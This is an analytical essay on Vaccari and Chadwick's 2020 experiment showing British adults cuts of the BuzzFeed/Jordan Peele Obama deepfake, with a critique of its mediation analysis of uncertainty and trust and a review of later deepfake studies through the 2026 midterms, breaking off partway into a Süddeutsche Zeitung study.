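# Vaccari and Chadwick's 2020 experiment on political deepfakes, uncertainty and trust in news

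## The fake Obama video and the design of the experiment

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In *Deepfakes and disinformation*, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) tested whether political deepfakes deceive viewers. They knew of no earlier academic research on the question. They showed 2,005 British adults one of three cuts of a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. The full video reveals that it is fake. The two cuts without the reveal fooled no more people than the full video, but they left more viewers unsure (about 36 percent against 27.5 percent). Unsure viewers reported less trust in the news they see on social media.

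### The BuzzFeed video

The video came out on 17 April 2018. BuzzFeed, an American news and entertainment company, made it with the actor and director Jordan Peele to warn the public about fakes. Obama appears to speak to the camera from what looks like the Oval Office. He first says that "our enemies can make it look like anyone is saying anything". His examples, as BuzzFeed News transcribed them, are that Killmonger, the villain of the film *Black Panther*, was right, that Ben Carson, a member of Trump's cabinet, is "in the sunken place", and that "President Trump is a total and complete dipshit".

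For the first 35 seconds the viewer sees only Obama. The fake Obama then says that he would never say these things, at least not in a public address, but that someone like Jordan Peele would. The screen splits to show Peele on the right, speaking the words in his impression of Obama, while the face on the left moves in time with his. This second half, the educational reveal, closes with advice to be more careful about what to trust on the internet. By the time Vaccari and Chadwick wrote, the video had nearly 15 million views across Facebook, YouTube and Twitter.

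Much of the video was faked with ordinary techniques. The voice is Peele's own. For the picture, BuzzFeed's video producer Jared Sosa used Adobe After Effects, a standard editing program, to paste Peele's mouth over Obama's and replace the jaw with one that followed Peele's movements. The result looked clumsy, according to BuzzFeed News' *How To Spot A Deepfake Like The Barack Obama–Jordan Peele Video*. Sosa then ran it through FakeApp, a free AI face-swapping program, which took about 56 hours to smooth it enough to be believable.

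Afchar, Nozick and colleagues (2018) explained in *MesoNet* that face-swapping of this kind relies on autoencoders. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds an approximate copy from that list. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the copy and the original picture. In the original version of the method, each face was 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, which the encoder reduced to 1,024.

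To swap faces, the maker trains one autoencoder on pictures of person A and another on pictures of person B, with both sharing a single encoder. The shared encoder tends to capture what varies between pictures of either person, such as lighting, position and expression, while each decoder learns the lasting features of its own person. The maker then encodes a picture of A and decodes it with B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's expression. Repeating this for each frame and merging the new faces into the footage produces the fake. The faces often look slightly blurred because compression loses fine detail. Applied to Sosa's rough composite, such a network would presumably have redrawn the face as Obama's while keeping the expression of the pasted-in mouth.

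Some doubt remains about how FakeApp worked, because its method was never public. *Celeb-DF* (2019) lists it among the implementations of the autoencoder method, while *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) mentions only a rumour that it followed FaceSwap, an open-source program with a shared encoder and two decoders. Vaccari and Chadwick attributed deepfakes to a different technique, generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other. That was probably wrong for this video, but it doesn't affect the experiment, because participants saw only the finished video.

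### Why a fake might deceive, and why doubt might matter

Vaccari and Chadwick got their idea from a second video. In April 2018, a clip of two men on a motorbike snatching a child spread on WhatsApp in India and set off eight weeks of mob violence that killed at least nine innocent people. The footage came from a Pakistani campaign about child abduction, but somebody had cut out the part where one of the men gets off the motorbike and holds up a sign urging viewers to look after their children. Removing the reveal from the BuzzFeed video would recreate this situation in a survey.

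One reason to expect the video to fool people was the realism heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people trust what they see more than what they read, because pictures and sound resemble everyday experience. Sundar explains the reasoning in *The MAIN Model* (2008), a chapter on how young people judge digital media. A writer has to put an event into words and a reader has to interpret them, and either step can introduce error or deceit, whereas video seems to skip both.

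Sundar was rather cautious about this prediction. In several studies, college-age participants had rated text, with or without pictures, more favourably than audio or video, perhaps because they associated text with the stricter editing of newspapers. Later evidence supports a modest version of the idea. Tech Policy Press' *Video may be more believable than text but not necessarily more persuasive* describes research in which video clearly affected belief but had only a limited advantage in persuading people. The researchers were testing unmanipulated material, however.

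Vaccari and Chadwick also drew on fluency, the ease people feel when taking in something familiar. People tend to mistake that ease for a sign of truth, so a fake video of a famous politician may feel true because the face and voice are familiar, regardless of what is said. Viewers also seemed poorly equipped to detect fakes. Vaccari and Chadwick cited a 2018 study by Rössler and colleagues in which people identified manipulated videos correctly only about half the time, roughly what they would achieve by guessing.

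Someone who does not fall for a fake may still not know what to believe, and Vaccari and Chadwick gave this outcome as much weight as deception. They distinguished uncertainty from ambivalence. An ambivalent person has conflicting opinions about a choice, and more information only intensifies the conflict, whereas an uncertain person lacks the information to decide and could settle the matter with the right information. A deepfake makes accurate information harder to get, because a viewer can no longer take a recording as proof and has to check it, so it should increase uncertainty in particular.

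Vaccari and Chadwick leaned towards the view that uncertainty reduces trust, citing studies of business decisions, online shopping and market research in which greater uncertainty went with less trust. Some scholars instead treat trust as a solution to uncertainty, since people who cannot check everything have to rely on someone. On that view, doubt could even increase trust. The closest precedent was a 2018 study by Van Duyn and Collier, which found that reading tweets by prominent people about fake news lowered trust in news. Since deepfakes circulate mostly on social media, Vaccari and Chadwick expected them to lower trust in news there. They feared that a public used to doubting everything would give up on finding the truth, and that dishonest politicians could exploit the doubt to escape blame, a worry close to what others call the liar's dividend.

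They stated three hypotheses, each comparing a deceptive cut with the full video:

- **H1:** people who watch a deceptive cut are more likely to believe the false statement.
- **H2:** they are more likely to be uncertain about it.
- **H3:** that uncertainty, in turn, lowers their trust in news on social media.

H3 concerns an indirect effect, the part of an effect that occurs through an intermediate variable, in this case uncertainty. Vaccari and Chadwick did not expect the deceptive cuts to change trust in any other way.

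### How the experiment worked

In a survey experiment, respondents all answer the same questions, but a computer randomly assigns each person one version of a text, picture or video to see during the survey. The researchers then compare the answers of the groups that saw different versions.

Comparing the groups would mean little if people had not been assigned to them at random. People who come across a fake Obama video in daily life probably differ from people who don't. They may spend more time on social media, or already distrust the news. Random assignment spreads such traits evenly across the groups, apart from chance, including traits that nobody thought to measure. A difference too large to be explained by chance must then come from the videos. Even with about 670 people in each group, two groups that saw the same video could easily differ by chance by four or five percentage points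 on an answer that some 30 percent of people give.

The respondents came from an online panel that the polling company Opinium Research had recruited. About a third of those invited took part. The sample resembled the British adult population fairly closely in age, gender and education, though people who join survey panels are not a random draw from the public. Respondents first answered 29 questions about themselves, their political attitudes and their use of social media, including how far they trusted the news there. Chadwick (2020), in *New article*, a post on his own website, explained that the video then appeared near the end of the survey in the form of a realistic YouTube clip. Respondents could replay it once. The lottery assigned them to three cuts:

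| Cut | Viewers | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, 4 seconds | 653 | Only the sentence insulting Trump |
| Deceptive, 26 seconds | 683 | The opening of the video, up to and including the insult |
| Full video, 70 seconds | 669 | The same opening, then the educational reveal |

The shortest cut resembles the clips people often share on social media. The 26-second cut gave fluency more time to build up, but it also opens with the fake Obama's warning about fakes, which may have put some viewers on their guard. Vaccari and Chadwick acknowledged this and added that a milder sentence might have been easier to believe. If deepfakes in general do deceive people, both features made that harder for the experiment to detect.

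Respondents were reasonably attentive. All of them confirmed that they had been able to watch the video, and none left the page before it could have finished. Eighty-three had seen it before, and 35 admitted to looking it up afterwards. Vaccari and Chadwick kept all of these people in the analysis because dropping respondents based on answers given after the video can undo the balance between groups that random assignment creates.

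Vaccari and Chadwick measured belief by asking participants, "Did Barack Obama ever call Donald Trump a 'dipshit'?" Participants could answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". "Yes" counted as deception and "I don't know" as uncertainty. The researchers chose the least plausible sentence in the video to make the test of deception strict. They included the word "ever" so that people would report what they believed about Obama, because a narrower question might have led them to just recall the clip.

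Many survey researchers discard "I don't know" answers as missing data. Vaccari and Chadwick followed the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who had argued that such answers are meaningful. They reasoned that on a question of fact, "I don't know" simply indicates that a person lacks the information to decide. It also spares respondents the embarrassment of being asked directly whether the video had confused them. Refusing to answer is different, and is more common when a question is too personal.

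This reading is sensible, but someone can be certain that the video is fake and still not know what Obama has called Trump in private. Vaccari and Chadwick accepted that the word "ever" might have inflated uncertainty for this reason, but replied that it would have done so equally in all three groups. That may not be quite right, because only the full video contains the line in which the fake Obama says he would not talk this way "at least not in a public address", which could lead viewers to think he might do so elsewhere. Vaccari and Chadwick also did not ask whether people thought the video was genuine, so they went a step beyond their question when they wrote, in Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here*, that the deceptive cuts left people unsure whether Obama really was speaking.

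Vaccari and Chadwick asked respondents how much they trusted "the news and information about politics and public affairs" that they saw on social media. Respondents could answer "A great deal", "Somewhat", "A little", "Not at all" or "I don't know". Because the question concerns an attitude, the researchers treated "I don't know" as a sign of ambivalence for this question and excluded the 6.5 percent who chose it. They had also measured trust before the video, so they could control for each person's starting level. The question covers only political news on social media. In May 2020 the *Washington Post* published the researchers' summary of the study under a headline that its editors had changed, and Chadwick told readers to ignore the headline because it somewhat misrepresented the findings.

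A trust rating has no natural unit, so researchers often express effects on trust in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. The size of an effect is the gap between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. In an invented example, answers run from 0 to 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and one group has a mean of 1.00 and the other 0.92. The gap of 0.08 is a tenth of a standard deviation. If the answers followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. By a common convention, even 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect. Using standard deviations also lets researchers compare results from a four-step rating with those from, say, a ten-point scale in another experiment.

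Every group watched some version of the deepfake, so there was no control group that saw an unrelated video or no video. Vaccari and Chadwick defended this by saying that their hypotheses were about different versions of the same deepfake. But it makes differences between the groups harder to interpret. If more people are unsure after a deceptive cut than after the full video, the cut may have created doubt, or the reveal in the full video may have removed doubt that people already had. Many Britons who had seen neither would presumably say they did not know whether Obama had ever used that word about Trump. The full video is not a neutral baseline for trust either, because it is also a deepfake and ends with a warning to be wary of what people find online, which could by itself lower viewers' trust in news on social media.

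## What the experiment found and what its statistics support

### Belief and uncertainty

Across the whole sample, 16 percent of respondents answered "Yes" to the question whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit", 33.2 percent answered "I don't know" and 50.8 percent answered "No". Vaccari and Chadwick were surprised that only half rejected such an improbable claim. The answers varied with the video, and the "No" column below is the remainder after the other two:

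| Video | "Yes" (deception) | "I don't know" (uncertainty) | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, 4 seconds | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| Deceptive, 26 seconds | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video, 70 seconds | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

Under H1, the deceptive cuts should have produced more "Yes" answers than the full video, but they produced slightly fewer. Vaccari and Chadwick tested the differences with a logistic regression, which compares the odds of an answer between groups. Relative to the full video, the coefficient was −0.152 for the 4-second cut (p = .311) and −0.035 for the 26-second cut (p = .807). The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the videos had identical effects, and researchers usually call a result significant only if it is below .05. Vaccari and Chadwick therefore rejected H1. A rough calculation from their percentages, with the two deceptive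 cuts combined, puts the difference in "Yes" answers between about −5 and +2 percentage points, so removing the reveal might have fooled a few more people, but not many.

The results supported H2. The coefficients for "I don't know" were 0.353 for the 4-second cut (p = .003) and 0.432 for the 26-second cut (p < .001), so the odds of being unsure were about 1.4 and 1.5 times as high as after the full video. Both results remained significant after correction for two comparisons. The two deceptive cuts did not differ significantly from each other, so the extra viewing time and the opening warning about fakes made no visible difference, though their effects could have cancelled out.

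On balance, the reveal seems to have shifted answers from "I don't know" to "No" without affecting the share of "Yes" answers. Vaccari and Chadwick connected this with earlier research in which fact-checking did little to change false beliefs. But it's odd that 16.9 percent said "Yes" after the reveal showed them that the voice was Peele's. Some of them may have believed that Obama had used the word in private, which the question allowed. Others may have answered carelessly or reported what they had heard in the clip.

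The failure of H1 does not show that the deepfake deceived nobody, because every group heard the insult. If only 5 percent of Britons would have answered "Yes" without seeing any version, the video tripled that share in all three groups, and comparing the groups could not show the increase. If 16 percent would have said "Yes" anyway, the video deceived hardly anyone. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because it tested only the narrower question of whether the reveal reduces false belief.

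### How the indirect effect on trust arises

Vaccari and Chadwick tested H3 with mediation analysis, which separates a treatment's indirect effect, the part that passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator, from the rest of its effect. Here the mediator was uncertainty. They combined the two deceptive cuts and compared them with the full video.

In the first step, watching a deceptive cut raised the probability of answering "I don't know" by 8.5 percentage points. In the second step, people who were unsure scored 0.175 lower on trust than others who had seen the same kind of video and reported the same trust beforehand. The published averages of about 0.7 imply that the trust scale ran from 0 ("Not at all") to 3 ("A great deal").

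The indirect effect is the product of these two effects, 0.085 × −0.175, or about −0.015. For every 100 viewers, 8.5 more were unsure after a deceptive cut than after the full video. If uncertainty reduced each of those 8.5 people's trust by 0.175, average trust across all 100 would fall by about 0.015.

Vaccari and Chadwick used a bootstrap to measure how precise this figure was. They drew 5,000 new samples from the respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a sample, and repeated the calculation for each. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.026 to −0.007. Since it excluded zero, they considered H3 confirmed.

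Even taken at face value, the video's indirect effect on trust was tiny. The standard errors in the paper imply that trust scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7. The indirect effect was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, while unsure people scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than others.

The remaining part, the direct effect, was 0.005 and not significant (p = .887). In a linear model such as this one, as Loeys, Moerkerke and Vansteelandt (2015), in *A cautionary note on the power of the test*, explain, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect:

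total effect = 0.005 + (−0.015) = −0.010

The experiment did not show that the deceptive videos lowered average trust in news on social media, because the total effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Vaccari and Chadwick reported the group averages in their twelfth endnote. Mean trust was 0.673 after the 4-second cut, 0.711 after the 26-second cut and 0.707 after the full video, and the differences were not significant (p = .627). The group that saw the 26-second cut had both the most uncertainty and the highest average trust.

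The experiment also did not show that the deepfakes left trust unchanged. With a standard error of roughly 0.034, the total effect could plausibly be between −0.08 and +0.06, or about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

Vaccari and Chadwick have a reasonable answer for not finding a total effect. *Power Anomalies in Testing Mediation*, an article in *Psychological Science*, describes how a test of the total effect can have far less power (the probability of detecting a real effect) than a test of the indirect effect, even when the two effects are the same size. By a rough calculation, an experiment would need about 40 times as many respondents (70,000 to 80,000) to have a good chance of detecting a total effect of −0.015.

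Loeys and colleagues agree that researchers who mainly care about mediation need not find a significant total effect first. They found that false positives become more common when researchers look for an indirect effect only after failing to find a total one, but this matters less here because H3 was about an indirect effect from the start. Their more relevant warning is that the extra power of testing the indirect effect depends on assuming that nothing outside the model influences both the mediator and the outcome. A test of the total effect does not need this assumption.

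### Whether uncertainty caused the lower trust

The experiment randomly assigned people to videos, so the 0.085 is a causal estimate. The −0.175 is not, because it compares people who said "I don't know" with people who gave another answer. These groups were not randomly assigned and may differ in many ways.

Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary experiment in which some calculus students take weekly quizzes. The researchers want to know whether quizzes raise grades by making students study more. Students who love mathematics study more, and they also do other things that improve their grades. A regression's estimate of the effect of studying will include the benefit of all those other things. Randomly assigning the quizzes does not prevent this, and the analysis may show a large mediated effect where there is none.

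Something similar could easily have happened with the Obama video. People who pay little attention to politics may be more likely to say they don't know what Obama called Trump, and may also have less trust in political news on social media. Distrust could also cause uncertainty, since someone who distrusts social media has good reason to be unsure about a YouTube clip of Obama swearing. The researchers asked about Obama before trust, according to their summary on Good Authority, but participants could already have distrusted social media before the survey.

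Suppose that uncertainty has no effect on trust, that the videos do not affect trust in any other way, and that the whole gap of −0.175 comes from such differences between people. The deceptive cuts would still make another 8.5 percent of people unsure, and the analysis would still produce an indirect effect of −0.015. It would also produce a false direct effect of about +0.015, which would cancel the indirect one. Vaccari and Chadwick found a direct effect of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.034, which fits this account about as well as it fits theirs. The bootstrap doesn't correct the problem, because it measures only random sampling error and each new sample would contain the same bias.

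Vaccari and Chadwick anticipated part of the objection. They controlled for trust before the video, which was practically unrelated to uncertainty (a coefficient of −0.003). This is evidence that distrustful people were not just more likely to be unsure. But the earlier measure of trust seems to have been weak. Together with uncertainty and which video people saw, it accounted for only 7.5 percent of the variation in trust afterwards, and two measures of the same attitude in one survey should be much more closely related. Controlling for trust also would not remove every other difference between participants, such as a general habit of answering "I don't know".

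The analysis of trust left out the 6.5 percent of respondents who answered "I don't know" to the trust question. These people were presumably more likely than others to be unsure about Obama too. Excluding them is understandable, since they gave no rating, but it selects people by an answer they gave after the video. Vaccari and Chadwick had avoided doing this with respondents who already knew the clip.

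### The defence in the endnote

Vaccari and Chadwick defended their analysis in the endnote that reports the average trust scores, but acknowledged that using a mediator measured after the treatment can bias the results. They cited *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018). Of 75 political science experiments published in three leading journals between 2012 and 2014, 35 risked this bias by dropping people or adjusting the results based on something the treatment could have changed.

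Montgomery and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how serious the bias can be. They asked about 1,200 Americans whether they would keep a Colorado judge in office, and told half of them that Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Hearing this lowered support by 0.214 on a four-point scale. But among people who said afterwards that the judge's ideology was close to their own, it appeared to raise support by 0.257. The people who felt close to her after hearing about Trump were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing about him, so the two groups were no longer comparable.

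The endnote's defence rests on two quotations, one of them from Montgomery and colleagues, who mention designs with "a treatment that affects the mediator but not the outcome". Vaccari and Chadwick argued that their experiment qualified because the videos affected uncertainty but did not significantly affect trust. But the original passage is about experiments in which researchers manipulate the mediator directly, in addition to the main treatment. Such an experiment might show everyone the same deepfake and then randomly choose who receives information that settles whether it is real. Vaccari and Chadwick randomised only which video each participant saw.

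In the other quotation, from *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014), Pearl wrote that covariates (additional variables that researchers adjust for) need not be measured before treatment "as long as they are causally unaffected by the treatment". Vaccari and Chadwick inserted "including mediators" in square brackets, which changes the meaning. Even on their reading the condition fails, because according to H2 the treatment did affect uncertainty, the mediator. Two pages later Pearl explains that randomising the treatment does not remove hidden factors that affect both the mediator and the outcome.

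The endnote's defence is also hard to reconcile with H3, and it does not justify the causal claim. If the videos truly had no effect on trust, they could have lowered it through uncertainty only if something else raised it by the same amount, which Vaccari and Chadwick did not expect. Moreover, a non-significant difference is not proof of no difference, as Montgomery and colleagues stress in another context.

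There is a way to estimate the effect of uncertainty that relies only on the lottery. Vaccari and Chadwick did not publish it, but their figures are enough for a rough version. Assume, as they did, that the videos could change trust only by changing uncertainty. The total effect of −0.010 must then come entirely from the extra 8.5 percent of viewers whom the deceptive cuts made unsure. Dividing one by the other gives the average effect on those viewers:

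−0.010 / 0.085 ≈ −0.12

This is an instrumental variable estimate. Montgomery and colleagues describe the same method for experiments in which some people do not receive the treatment they were randomly assigned. The result is fairly close to −0.175, but its standard error is about 0.034 / 0.085, or 0.4. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about −0.9 to +0.7 on a scale only three points long, so the data can neither confirm nor exclude an effect of uncertainty on trust. The assumption may also be wrong. If the warning at the end of the full video lowered trust by itself, the comparison would understate the harm the deceptive cuts did.

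A better test of mediation would need a different experiment. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends building the test into the design instead of regressing outcomes on measured mediators. Researchers could, for instance, create several versions of a fake that produce very different amounts of doubt and see whether trust falls as doubt rises. The three versions of the Obama video are poorly suited to this because the two deceptive ones produced almost the same amount of doubt.

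### Other limits of the design

Because every group saw the deepfake, the extra 8.5 points of uncertainty could mean that deceptive clips create doubt or that the reveal removes it. Vaccari and Chadwick drew both conclusions. For the second, they wrote that the full video increased trust by reducing uncertainty, which rests on the same calculation with the sign reversed. The difference matters to anyone worried about deepfakes, because if the reveal removes doubt, a deceptive clip might leave people no less certain than if they had never seen it.

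The word "ever" matters more for the overall level of uncertainty than for this difference. The 36 percent figure is not a good estimate of how many people a deepfake confuses, because it includes anyone who was unsure what Obama might have called Trump in private.

The crude insult and the opening hint in the 26-second cut are good reasons not to generalise from the failure of H1. The experiment did not test a fake that contained a believable statement and no warning.

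Asking respondents directly whether the video looked genuine would have separated those who doubted the video from those who recognised the fake but were unsure about Obama. Vaccari and Chadwick decided against this because they expected many people to guess and thought those who had fallen for the fake might not want to admit it. Both concerns are fair, although guessing would have added noise to all three groups.

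The experiment also has limitations in how far its results apply outside the survey. Respondents saw one video once, without friends commenting on it, algorithms selecting it or other messages contradicting it. The trust question covered social media as a whole, although people may trust one platform more than another. Vaccari and Chadwick kept it general to save space and avoid signalling what interested them. They also noted on Good Authority that Americans might have reacted differently, though 99 percent of the British public knew of both Obama and Trump.

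Finally, lower trust is not necessarily harmful. Vaccari and Chadwick feared that it would turn into cynicism and make people less careful about what they share. But they accepted that it might reflect scepticism, which can protect people from false information if they still recognise and value accurate reports. Their trust question could not show whether lower trust reflected cynicism or scepticism.

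### The newspaper headline

Chadwick objected to the *Washington Post* headline *'Deepfakes' are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* (2020). The experiment asked only about political news on social media, so it provided no evidence about newspapers, television or news in general. Chadwick said the editors replaced the original headline moments before publication without consulting the researchers. He considered the article itself accurate, and it did cover only news on social media. But it also contained the claim, in a subheading that remains in the Good Authority version, that deepfakes reduce trust in that news, although average trust did not differ significantly between the three groups.

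## Later experiments on deception and trust, 2021 to 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 experiment. Searches in December 2026 found no other study in which some people saw a deepfake with its reveal, others saw the same deepfake without it, and researchers then measured belief, uncertainty and trust in news, though the searches may have missed one. Vaccari and Chadwick's results so far rest on one video and one British sample. Other researchers have tested parts of the experiment separately, mostly with a control group that saw no fake, which the 2020 design lacked.

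### Whether deepfakes deceive

The most useful test of deception dates from autumn 2020 but appeared in a journal only in 2025. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make new deepfakes. In the first of two experiments, they placed an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a senator who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination, among real news stories in an imitation Facebook feed. Some of their 5,724 American respondents saw the scandal as a deepfake video, while others heard a recording or read a text. Other groups saw a skit by an impersonator, an ordinary attack advertisement or no fake.

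The video deceived 42 percent of those who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a release from Lucas's university, WashU. The differences were not significant. This counts against the realism heuristic, under which the video should have deceived a larger share of people than the text.

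The 42 percent is far above the 16 percent who answered "Yes" about Obama, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Barari and colleagues built their fake to be believed, with no opening hint about fakes and no absurd insult. They also seem to have used a looser definition of deception. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, described the deceived in an early draft of the study as people who thought the scandal was probably real. Some respondents who would have chosen "I don't know" in the British survey could have met that definition. Because the scandal was new, fewer people could have believed it for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

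In the second experiment, the same respondents tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21 percent recognised a short fake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial remark about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent recognised one in which Trump announced his resignation. The more sensational a fake was, the more people generally spotted it. The 2020 experiment's clip of Obama calling Trump a "dipshit" is surely nearer the sensational end, so that experiment probably underestimated how well a less sensational fake would deceive people.

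Researchers still disagree about whether fake video is more effective than fake text. In an experiment with 2,085 people, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos of sex, corruption and prejudice scandals substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. An Irish experiment with homemade fakes about two party leaders had results closer to those of Barari and colleagues. The full headline of PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* adds that they "may not beat plain text misinformation". Dan measured reputation rather than belief, which may explain part of the disagreement.

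People are poor at telling fakes from real material by inspection. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, put accuracy at 55.5 percent overall and 57.3 percent for video. Both margins of error include 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. Training with feedback, help from AI and similar aids raised accuracy to about 65 percent. The literature search ended in October 2024, so these results come from older fakes.

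This is consistent with the low rate of deception in 2020. Participants in a detection test know that some items are fake, and they often have little besides appearance to judge them by. Someone who comes across a clip of Obama has no such warning, but can consider whether he would say such a thing. A viewer could therefore notice nothing wrong with the picture and still reject the claim.

### Damage without belief

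Michael Hameleers and three colleagues showed in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) that a deepfake can hurt its target even when nobody believes it. In 2021, they surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), the American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appear to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme speech against immigrants. Other participants watched a genuine political address.

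In both countries, people found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. The drop was largest among people who had already liked the politician, and most of it had disappeared by the end of the week.

Some participants read a fact-check straight after the video. It made them believe the video even less but did not restore the politician's reputation. If the damage had come from a minority who believed the clips and pulled down the average, it should have shrunk too. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher interviewed in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), offers an explanation: seeing a public figure do something bad can leave a bad feeling even in a viewer who knows the scene is synthetic. *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) likewise found across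 24 experiments that deepfakes heightened emotions.

The evidence on fact-checks conflicts, since Dan found that journalists' corrections did reduce the harm. In the early draft of the Warren study, the harm was about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale of warmth, compared with seeing no fake. Fake text and audio did not do significantly less harm than video.

Vaccari and Chadwick asked viewers whether Obama had said the words, but not whether the video changed their opinion of him. A viewer who answered "No" but thought slightly less of him would therefore have counted as unharmed.

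### Better fakes and the 2026 midterms

These videos look dated now. In 2018, BuzzFeed needed an impressionist, an editor and 56 hours of computing to fit a new mouth to existing footage of Obama. The Hameleers team still relied on voice actors, and their clips had small visual glitches. By 2026, political campaigns were generating entire videos of their opponents.

The best-known case is an advertisement by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas. It showed a synthetic version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon while delivering a monologue on God and gender. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, calls the monologue fabricated. Walker says more specifically that the advertisement stitched together real remarks, removed some of their context and changed some of the wording. That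 would make it harder to dismiss than the Obama video, because a voter who checks will find that Talarico did say something similar.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026. More than 70 percent carried no disclosure. Campaigns had spent over $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 on such advertisements in 2024, and the total later reached $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Much of this money did not pay for deepfakes, since the count includes videos that only use AI pictures in place of stock footage, such as a handshake. The group finds the videos through news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*),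 so it misses some and is most likely to miss convincing fakes without labels.

Talarico's win doesn't show that the advertisements failed, because an election has no control group. He might have won by more without the fakes, and Republicans, who ran most of the AI advertisements, lost heavily across the country for reasons that may have had nothing to do with the advertisements. Javaid (2026) nevertheless concluded, in the words of the headline, that *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Polling doesn't settle the question either, because people can only report having been fooled once they have found out. Rafferty (2026), in *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, relied on such self-reports.

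No experiment described here has measured how often people are deceived by fakes as good as those campaigns could buy in 2026. The share of people who detect a fake by its flaws has presumably fallen. Implausible content should still make viewers suspicious, because it does not depend on picture quality.

### Trust after exposure to a fake

Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, studied what happens when people learn that they have just seen or heard a deepfake. They gave 951 Germans a real or a fake item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. Participants then rated the credibility of audio-visual media before and after being told whether the item was real. Credibility fell among those who had received a fake, whatever the format, but did not change among those who had received a real item, so answering the same questions twice cannot by itself explain the fall.

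People also lost confidence in their ability to tell real from fake, even in the group that had seen only authentic material. Perhaps being asked to think about deepfakes was enough to lower their confidence.

The result strengthens the suspicion that the reveal in the full Obama video lowered trust by itself. Weikmann and colleagues' participants lost faith after the researchers had removed their uncertainty, whereas in H3 Vaccari and Chadwick attributed lower trust to viewers' remaining uncertainty.

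The evidence on trust in government is thinner. Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *False failures, real distrust*, showed people in the United States and Singapore an AI-generated still image of a collapsed bridge in their own country, presented as a social media post. Control groups saw nothing, and everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5. Among 303 Americans, average distrust was 3.48 after the image and 3.19 without it, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations (p = .04). Among 310 Singaporeans, the averages were 2.46 and 2.51, and did not differ significantly.

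Ahmed and colleagues suggest that polarised American politics makes people readier to blame the government. They may be right, but finding an effect in one country and not in another does not show that the countries differ. The difference between the two effects has a p value of about .08, by a rough calculation from the published averages. The empty control condition is a bigger problem, because a genuine photograph of a collapsed bridge might have raised distrust just as much. If so, the experiment shows how bad news affects people who believe it, and is only weak evidence about deepfakes.

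Surveys outside the laboratory make it hard to tell cause from effect, a problem that also undermined the second step of the 2020 mediation analysis. Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans during the 2024 presidential election and a similar number after it. Those who thought they had seen more synthetic campaign material had less confidence in the election. But Christoffersen did not assign anyone to see such material, and people who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect that what they see is fake.

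### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

The strongest evidence on trust comes from a newspaper that could follow its readers for months. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ invited subscribers by email, and a small share of website visitors by pop-up, to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94 percent were subscribers. For about 6,000, the researchers could link the answers to records of what they later read and whether they cancelled their subscriptions.

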